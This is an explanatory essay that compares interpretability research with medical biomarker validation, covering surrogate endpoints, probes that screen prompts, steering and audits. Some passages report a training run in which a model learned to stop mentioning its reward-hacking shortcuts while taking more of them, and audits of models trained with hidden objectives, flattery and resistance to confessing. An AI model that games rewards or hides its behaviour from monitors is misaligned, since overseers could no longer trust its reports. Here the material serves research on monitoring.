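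Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity*, part of a proposed set of standards for circuit claims, recommends choosing a numerical criterion for a match before looking for one, because researchers could otherwise pick whichever aspect happens to agree. *External Validity* rates the evidence for induction heads as the strongest in the field. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, and researchers have identified them in several GPT families, Pythia and LLaMA. Researchers match these heads by what they do, which is much easier to compare across networks than their position or connections.

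### Clear-cut cases and rare ones

Spectrum bias occurs when a medical test looks better than it should because researchers evaluated it on clear-cut cases, such as patients who are severely ill or perfectly healthy. A benchmark that mixes requests for bomb-making instructions with requests for recipes has the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues examined the borderline cases by changing harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, such as replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. Probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When these requests were reworded further but kept harmless, accuracy returned to 83% to 100%, so the probes had been responding largely to the phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

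The Gemini results show a milder version of the same problem. The redesigned probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, so a single specificity figure would depend on how many of each the test set contained.

As with the ovarian cancer test described earlier, even good specificity may be inadequate when the condition is rare. Suppose a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens a million prompts.

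| Attacks among a million prompts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

The first row resembles a balanced benchmark. In the last row, one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and more than 99% of alarms are false. Even if the detector caught every attack, just under 1% of its alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true, it could flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,500. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, we would need to test about 31,500 harmless prompts that resemble real traffic and get no false alarms.

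Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set their thresholds. They also tested a two-stage system in which the probe handles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. A second detector helps most when its mistakes differ from the first's. If the detector in the table sent every alarm to an equally accurate second detector whose errors were unrelated, about 47% of the alarms confirmed by both would be true. If both detectors reacted to the word "kill", the gain would be much smaller.

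### A second cohort of people

Interpretability researchers have also used a network to look for a medical biomarker, and both fields' ideas of a cohort apply to that study. For *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire worked with Prima Mente, which developed Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network trained on human DNA. Dying cells release DNA fragments into the blood, and Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from them. The data contained more than 30 billion fragments, but they came from 81 people, so the sample size for a claim about patients is 81.

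To find out what the classifier was using, Goodfire trained an SAE on the last layer of Pleiades and estimated how much each latent contributed to the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

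They then tested fragment length without the network. Seven measures of length in each of 354 DNA regions gave 2,478 candidate markers. The researchers repeated their selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training group, kept the 11 markers chosen at least 90 times, and combined them in a logistic regression. They tested this model on 25 people from a separate study, who differed from the training group in age and how doctors had diagnosed them.

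| Markers in the classifier | AUC in the second cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the other markers. That may be right, but with only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to be sure. The researchers also tried two further combinations on the same people, so the top score of 0.84 is probably partly due to luck. On a Parkinson's dataset, the final classifier's AUC was 0.51. The researchers suggest that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that failed to generalise to new data would give the same result.

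The second cohort is independent in the sense that matters for a biomarker because it consists of different people from a different study. The work is a pilot for phase 2 of the five-phase scheme. It compares people with and without an existing diagnosis, but reports no accuracy target set in advance and no check that laboratories get the same readings. It also does not follow the PRoBE design of collecting blood before anyone knows the outcome. Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept, acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected, and says tests in larger cohorts are under way.

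Those cohorts can show whether fragment length indicates Alzheimer's disease, but not whether Pleiades relies on it, because that is a claim about one network. To test that claim, researchers would have to change the length information inside Pleiades and see whether its diagnoses changed.

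## Must a marker be a cause?

Fragment length could help diagnose Alzheimer's disease even if it plays no part in the illness. PSA does not cause prostate cancer, and removing it from the blood would not affect the tumour. A diagnostic marker only has to be accurate in the people who take the test. The requirements are stricter when researchers use a marker to judge a treatment, because the treatment may change the marker without helping the patient.

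### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers use a surrogate endpoint, such as bone density in osteoporosis trials, mainly because the outcome that matters to patients would take years to observe. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate. They warn that these trials are often too small and short to reveal much about harms.

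The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a surrogate can mislead. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. CAST first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, so treatment had worked in every participant as measured by the surrogate. It then randomly assigned the patients to a drug or a placebo.

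NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 43 patients in the drug group died this way, compared with 16 in the placebo group. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not give either drug to heart attack survivors whose irregular beats cause few or no symptoms.

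In the year that the investigators stopped both drugs, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have no effect on the true outcome, and vice versa. He turned this into two main conditions:

λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

Here λ is the rate at which patients die (or have some other outcome) at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. The first condition requires that patients with the same S have the same risk whichever treatment they receive. The second requires that S predicts the outcome.

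CAST violated the first condition. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, deaths should have fallen. The drugs must have affected survival in some other way, which the investigators could not identify.

A surrogate that meets the conditions for one treatment may fail them for another. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs. The FDA's practice of qualifying a marker for a stated context of use reflects the same concern.

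Researchers often apply the definition as four checks, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* sets out for a multiple sclerosis drug. The treatment must improve the true outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the outcome and surrogate must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must stop being statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. A small trial can pass the last check because it has too few patients to detect the remaining effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* objects that the definition is also probably unrealistic, since few surrogates will account for all of a treatment's effect.

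### Detecting, steering and retraining

Developers can use a reading from inside a network in at least three ways, which need different evidence.

| Use | Medical counterpart | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A probe flags prompts for review | Diagnostic marker | The reading separates the two kinds of prompt in real traffic |
| A developer steers the model along a direction | Drug aimed at a target | Changing the direction changes the behaviour without much other damage |
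| A developer checks a probe to see whether retraining has removed a behaviour | Surrogate endpoint | Retraining changes the behaviour whenever it changes the reading |

Google's probes for cyberattack requests belong in the first row. They can work even if Gemini never uses the information they detect. Knowing why a probe works would still help to predict when it will fail, because a probe that relies on a coincidence, such as a full stop at the end of a passage, will fail when that coincidence no longer holds.

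Lecture slides from the University of Washington list four reasons why surrogate endpoints fail. Each has a plausible counterpart in a network, though the examples here are hypothetical.

| Why the surrogate fails | Hypothetical example in a network |
|---|---|
| The surrogate is not on the causal path to the disease | A probe reads information that the model never uses, so erasing it changes nothing |
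| The treatment affects only one of several causal paths | Steering blocks one route to a harmful answer, but the model reaches it by another |
| The treatment works through a path that bypasses the surrogate | Retraining removes the behaviour, but the probe's reading stays the same |
| The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease | Steering a model towards honesty also damages its arithmetic |

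### From correlation to intervention

Researchers usually choose latents by how closely their activity follows a behaviour, then steer or ablate them to try to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a correlational method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter the size of the first. They picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

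A simpler case shows why correlations can't establish what causes a model's output. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are equal on every natural prompt, and the model's output is h₂. The formulas h₁ and 6h₂ − 5h₁ would give the same outputs on all those prompts, so testing more of them would not reveal which formula is right. But if a researcher raises h₁ by 1 and leaves h₂ alone, the output should change by 0 according to the formula h₂, by 1 according to h₁, and by −5 according to 6h₂ − 5h₁.

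Guo and colleagues prove a general version. If the average edit moves activations in a direction in which they don't naturally vary, correlational evidence is compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless researchers have other grounds for ruling out some of the possible formulas.

In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed range of variation. This is partly because they divided the prompts into groups of at most eleven, which can vary in at most ten directions. A larger sample would cover more directions, so the theorem may be less restrictive in practice than this result suggests.

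Researchers who have the network itself can avoid the problem by using its gradient, ∇F, which gives the change in the output F for a tiny change in each activation. If Δ is the edit, its predicted effect is

α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. The alternative is to fit a linear probe that relates the output to the latent's reading across prompts, then multiply its slope by the average change that the edit makes to the reading. Call this second prediction ρ. The gap between the two has three parts:

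ρ − α = s + c − e

Let ū be the average edit, γ the average gradient, and v the change that would normally occur across all the activations when the reading changes by the same amount.

| Term | Formula | Where the error comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, s | ρ − v · γ | The slope across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt | The output jumps at a threshold and is flat on either side |
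| Omitted variable, c | v · γ − ū · γ | The edit changes only some of the activations that normally change together | Raising h₁ without h₂ |
| Edit-gradient covariance, e | α − ū · γ | The edit is larger on prompts where the model is more or less sensitive to it | Ablating a latent that rarely fires but matters when it does |

When the output is h₂, the probe predicts a change of 1, but the true effect of raising h₁ is 0, so the whole gap comes from c. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, so the covariance term is always zero for it.

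Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They used four language models, each with an SAE at one layer. The second column below covers small steering edits to latents with large probe slopes. The last two columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output.

| Model | Median steering effect, as a share of the probe's prediction | Ablation sign correct, gradient | Ablation sign correct, probe |
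|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.76% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.37% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 97% | 35% |

The probe's predictions for steering were typically between 130 and 400 times too large, while the gradient's were almost exactly right. The sign comparison is slightly biased against the probe because it counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe read only the last token, where many of the latents never fire. Probes that averaged over every token avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

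Gradients are reliable only for fairly small edits. When the researchers steered by as much as a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still nearly always predicted the direction of the effect correctly. At five times that strength, most predictions were off by more than half their size. Gradients therefore can't replace testing a strong edit at full strength.

The choice of score also affects which latent a researcher would pick. In 28 comparisons at the highest observed activation, the latent ranked first by the gradient had the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with three times for the correlational method and once for the probe's slope. But a large effect does not show that the latent's label is right. Correlations remain useful for shortlisting latents, while steering or ablation results provide the evidence for what an edit does.

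### How often do claims go beyond the method?

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers use stronger causal language than their methods support. They had Claude Opus 4.5 extract 186 claims from 50 papers and place each claim's method and wording on the causal ladder described earlier (association, intervention, counterfactual).

The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims and two rungs for 12.4%. A typical one-rung gap occurs when researchers patch some components and then say they have found "the circuit". Claims in abstracts were no more likely to have a gap than claims elsewhere. On average, 64% of the claims in a circuit-discovery paper had a gap, compared with 35% in an applied paper.

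Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims using identical instructions. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, and the wording score fell below the target of 0.6. The share of claims rated as having a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across models. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of claims this time, without the tools and human oversight it had in the first round.

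People's role was limited to defining the rungs, reviewing the example ratings given to the models, and arranging a check of 43 claims against the original papers. The check found no errors in 84% of the claims. The models may agree partly because they were trained on the same interpretability papers.

The audit's results depend heavily on how the raters read ordinary verbs. Their instructions put "encodes" on the top rung, so a probing study that says a model "encodes" grammar has a two-rung gap. Yet Joshi and colleagues treat "X encodes Y" as a claim of association in their checklist for authors, which would leave no gap. They acknowledge that many papers use the word loosely, and say that the 53.5% figure is not evidence that the findings are wrong. The audit does show that readers can easily take many claims to be stronger than the evidence supports.

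### Misleading interventions

Intervening gives better evidence about causes than correlation does, but an edit can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. The network's response may then not show how it normally works. Mechanistic Validity recommends a safeguard from pharmacology, the dose-response curve. To produce one, researchers apply the intervention at five or more strengths and measure both the target behaviour and an unrelated ability.

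In its invented example, steering at strength 5 raises a model's grammar accuracy from 62.1% to 71.8%. At strength 20, accuracy falls to 68.1%, and perplexity on general text, which measures how poorly the model predicts each word, has more than doubled from 18.4 to 41.2. A researcher who tried only strength 20 would see a real improvement in grammar but might miss that the edit was damaging the model.

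Patching a single direction can mislead more subtly, by activating a pathway that the model was not using. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2023. Suppose an activation has two parts. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second strongly affects the output, but is 0 for every natural review. Neither part explains how the model tells the reviews apart.

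Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction that combines both parts equally, copying from a positive review, (1, 0), into a negative one, (−1, 0). The patch replaces only the component along the diagonal, giving (0, 1). The second part is now active and the output changes, so the researcher may conclude that the diagonal direction carries sentiment. But copying the whole activation would give (1, 0) and have no effect. A patch along one direction that works better than a patch of the whole activation is therefore a warning sign. In the sentiment circuit described earlier, the full patch flipped more predictions than the direction alone, so this warning sign was absent, although a partial illusion could still be present.

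Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can make an important component look irrelevant. If either of two attention heads can supply the answer, removing one changes nothing. When other parts of a network compensate for the loss of a component, researchers call it the hydra effect. Mechanistic Validity compares this to how the body can compensate for a drug, and points out that removing a minor component can have a large effect if nothing backs it up. The effect of an ablation therefore depends on the rest of the network as well as on the component.

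Joshi and colleagues recommend both restoring a component in a run where the behaviour has failed and disrupting it in a run where the behaviour is intact. If restoring the component brings the behaviour back, it is sufficient under those conditions, but this doesn't show that it is necessary or that no other component would work as well.

### Several explanations for one network

Even careful interventions may not narrow the possible explanations to one. For example, a network might output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A" and combine the results. Both explanations predict the same output for every input, and a network with spare neurons might contain parts that fit each of them.

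*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in networks with random weights. The comparison with random networks discussed earlier would not solve this problem, because several rival explanations of the trained network could all pass it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of the problem. The first, underspecification, affects probes and SAEs. Many different solutions fit the same data, and researchers can reduce this by allowing only simpler explanations. Circuit methods have the second problem, overdetermination, in which several mechanisms in the network could each produce the behaviour. More targeted interventions are the better remedy for overdetermination.

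It is unclear how serious the problem is in large models, where nobody can list every possible explanation. Some rival explanations may also be compatible. The two accounts of the permutation networks described earlier seemed to conflict until Wu and colleagues found the structure that connected them.

A researcher may not need a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues propose matching the requirement to the task. Classifying inputs requires only a representation that keeps the classes separable. Steering may require only the region of activation space that holds a group of related concepts, while editing a single fact requires identifying the individual elements within that region. A company can therefore ignore most of this ambiguity if it uses a probe to flag prompts, but not if it claims to have found the mechanism behind deception.

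### Watching the results come in

Estimates from interventions also have ordinary sampling error, which is harder to handle when researchers check results as they arrive and stop once the results look good. A standard 95% confidence interval assumes that researchers chose the number of trials in advance. Repeated checks make it more likely that they will see a favourable result by chance.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a solution called a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends this far on each side of the average after n trials:

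bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The allowances δₙ for error at each check add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 trials, the freedom to check at any time raises the margin to 0.070, from 0.030 for a single check planned in advance.

A second version narrows the range again by imagining a gambler for each possible value of the true average. The gambler starts with £1 and bets that the scores will differ from that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. Researchers can therefore rule out any value whose gambler reaches £20, which happens quickly when the scores vary little.

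Asiaee tested both versions in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John". Each trial restored a circuit's activations during a run on an altered prompt and measured how much of the original behaviour returned, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Trials to show at least 0.90, simple version | Trials to show at least 0.90, betting version | Trials to show at least 0.95, betting version |
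|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The betting version makes the method practical, but all three circuits pass, so a tight bound on recovery cannot show whether the mechanism has three or thirteen heads.

The result also depends on which interventions the researchers choose. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified an image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To test it, Asiaee swapped units' activations between images and checked whether the simplified network gave the same answer as the original. The best simplification agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Researchers who claim "99% fidelity" therefore have to state the intervention, much as those who make a biomarker claim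 have to state the population.

Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then weight the results so that the average still describes the original mix of interventions. This is more useful for finding failures than for confirming success. In the image experiment, it raised the number of trials needed to show at least 90% agreement from 64 to 131. Researchers who test many circuits and report the best still need to correct for multiple comparisons.

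### Training against a surrogate

The hardest test of a surrogate is to train a model to improve it. In October 2026 Google described a case involving reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. During a small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts was also affecting the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results.

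During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who relied on the words alone would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

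In Prentice's terms, the training changed the surrogate through a pathway that did not involve the outcome. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline. This evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

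The case concerns written text, not internal features, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model against a probe. The model might learn to avoid the behaviour, or to carry it out in a way the probe doesn't detect. Google discovered the problem because it had measured the shortcuts separately from the mentions of them. Manyara and colleagues similarly urge clinical trial researchers to consider recording the true outcome, even when a surrogate is the main measure and the trial is too small to give a conclusive result for it.

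## Has acting on an internal feature improved any decision?

A biomarker can be accurate, and even causal, without improving decisions. Medical researchers therefore assess clinical utility separately, by comparing outcomes with and without the test. Few interpretability studies include an equivalent comparison. In those that do, simpler methods usually did as well as or better than methods that use internal features, with probes that screen prompts as the main exception.

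### Two trials of medical tests

Galleri is a blood test that checks DNA fragments for chemical patterns shared by many kinds of cancer. NHS-Galleri, the first randomised trial of such a test to report results, enrolled more than 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in eight regions of England. Participants gave three blood samples over two years. One group had annual Galleri tests in addition to the usual NHS screening, and the other had the usual screening alone.

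Screening detected 1,173 cancers in the Galleri group and 290 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026). But the trial's main goal was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, and the investigators found no significant difference between the groups in those diagnoses.

Supporters point to the Galleri group's 14% reduction in stage IV diagnoses, because the outlook at that stage is usually much worse. For 12 cancers that doctors often find late, the reduction grew from 9% in the first round of screening to 22% in the second and 26% in the third. The investigators had named stage IV as a secondary outcome in advance, and Charles Swanton, one of the trial's two leaders, calls the reduction clinically meaningful. If screening moved some cancers from stage IV to stage III,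 the combined total for the two stages would not show that benefit.

Sceptics can reply that a secondary result is weaker evidence when the main one has failed, and that cancer stage is only a surrogate for survival. The Galleri group also had 237 more cancers diagnosed (3,637 against 3,400). Some of these would have been found later anyway, but others might never have caused harm. Nobody yet knows whether the test saves lives. The investigators will analyse another 12 months of data on stage, and expect to look at deaths in a few years.

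TAILORx, which reported its main results in 2018, had a clearer outcome. It used a test that scores the risk of breast cancer recurrence from the activity of 21 genes in the tumour. The trial randomly assigned 6,711 women with intermediate scores to hormone therapy alone or with chemotherapy. After nine years, 83.3% of the first group and 84.3% of the second were alive with no recurrence or new invasive cancer, a difference within the margin set in advance. Most of these women could therefore skip chemotherapy, although those aged 50 or under with scores at the upper end of the intermediate range seemed to benefit from it.

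NHS-Galleri randomised who had the test, while TAILORx tested everyone and randomised treatment for women whose score did not settle which treatment to give. Either design can show whether acting on a marker helps people.

### Net benefit

Before running a trial, researchers can estimate whether a test is accurate enough to be worth using. One measure is net benefit. For n cases tested,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

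Here p is the decision threshold, the probability of disease at which acting and not acting seem equally good. Suppose a company would review up to 99 harmless prompts to catch one attack. Its threshold is then 1%, and each false alarm counts 1/99 as much as catching one attack. A monitor that never flags anything has a net benefit of zero.

The table applies the formula to two of the Gemini monitors described earlier, the redesigned probe and a language model that classifies the text of each prompt. It uses the error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured on short prompts, and assumes that 100 of every 100,000 prompts are attacks. Net benefit is per 100,000 prompts, so it can be read as a number of attacks caught.

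| Harmless prompts in the traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Probe | 91.4 | 699 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary | Language model | 91.4 | 300 | 88.4 |
| All about security | Probe | 91.4 | 6,693 | 23.8 |
| All about security | Language model | 91.4 | 14,086 | −50.9 |

On ordinary traffic, the language model is slightly better than the probe because it raises about 400 fewer false alarms. But the formula leaves out the cost of running the monitor. If the extra cost of running the language model on 100,000 prompts is more than the cost of reviewing 400 false alarms, the probe is the better choice. For a service used mainly by security professionals, the probe is clearly better, and the language model is worse than having no monitor.

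Researchers can also work backwards from the formula to the accuracy they need. In *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues (2016) derive targets from how common the disease is and how the benefit of a true positive compares with the harm of a false one. In this example, a monitor has to flag attacks at about ten times the rate it flags harmless prompts for its benefits to equal its harms. Bossuyt and colleagues add that even a marker that meets its target needs a study of what happens to patients when doctors use it.

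### Probes that screen prompts

A probe needs little computation because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. In January 2026 Anthropic described a system for blocking dangerous exchanges in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a classifier that needs more computation. The full system used about 40 times less computation than running a text-reading classifier on every exchange, and it refused only 0.05% of production traffic. The reduction in computation comes from the two-stage design as well as the probe. Still, Anthropic used the probe-based system to decide which exchanges to block, and got a large practical gain over a working alternative.

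It is less clear that this counts in favour of interpretability. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that a probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method, because nobody needs to understand the direction it has found. He counts such probes as simple baselines that interpretability has to beat.

### SAEs against linear probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had to decide whether to keep investing heavily in SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually reveal something as subtle as a model's goals, they should already make some useful task easier. They chose detecting harmful requests as the task. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a rule based on a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer coincidental patterns than a probe with thousands of weights.

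Both kinds of classifier were trained on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some contained new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests. Others turned a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model only to repeat it in capital letters.

The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this test. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents fit it but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which shows that the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

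The DeepMind team decided to deprioritize basic research on SAEs. They say this experiment alone would not have justified the decision, but other groups had found similar results, and SAEs had other known defects, such as missing features.

SAEs did help them find faults in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The corrections also helped the linear probe, so its near-perfect score partly reflects work done with SAEs. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can reveal many of the same faults, such as reading the passages that an ordinary probe scores highest. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers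 recall that SAEs often looked promising until they found a strong enough baseline.

Marks thinks the harmful-request experiment was a poor test. Even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe, because the experiment tests whether rules based on a few concepts generalise better, and they may not, for reasons unrelated to SAEs. He would rather test SAEs on tasks in which people use their understanding of the latents. In earlier work, he and his colleagues took a classifier of short biographies that relied on gender and removed the gender-related latents by hand, without needing data labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too.

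One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if probes succeed at it and SAEs do not, whatever the reason. That is right for someone choosing a monitor, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs describe the model correctly.

### Steering against prompting

Prompting is an obvious alternative to any steering method, since a user who wants a model to talk about baseball can ask it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. The benchmark also tested how well most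 of the methods detect concepts in text.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
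| SAE latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

Good detectors were often poor at steering. The linear probe was among the best at detection but steered worse than the SAE latents. Using labelled examples to choose a latent greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Guo and colleagues found the same gap between correlation and intervention, and these results measure it on a practical task.

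The SAE scores partly reflect bad labels. The benchmark took its concepts from automatic descriptions of the latents, so a mislabeled latent was scored on how well it produced a concept it may never have represented. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that choosing latents by their effect on the model's output improves steering. Latents chosen by what activates them were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

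Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents using the tags from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking and law. They filtered out latents that had little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag for each forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. For several of the forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

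The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs because the LoRA scores come from a different set of concepts. Simple tags such as "baseball" are easier to work into a reply than many of AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored better with them. But better labels seem to explain part of the gain, since SAEs nearly matched prompting on whether the concept appeared at all. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so the choice of label may matter more than Arad and colleagues' results suggest.

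Jørgensen and Hansen describe SAE steering as controlled damage to the model. They do not recommend it for products, and consider it more useful for checking whether a latent's label is right. The evidence favours prompting for controlling a model's output. Prompting may not be an option when the aim is to suppress something the model would hide or deny, but AxBench did not test that case.

### Audits with and without the tools

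An audit is closer to the decisions interpretability researchers have in mind. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, without telling the teams what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Some of the successful teams used SAEs, but they also had access to the training data, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of one tool from the skill of its users. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning, without interpretability, was a good baseline on this task.

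AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. In each condition, the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it made 16 attempts per model. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

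| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and a summary of another agent's tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. A second AI writes many varied openings for the model to continue, and the auditor reads the continuations. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, these tools were no better than chat.

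Tools that examine a model's internals helped on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9% on this group, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit for any group as a whole.

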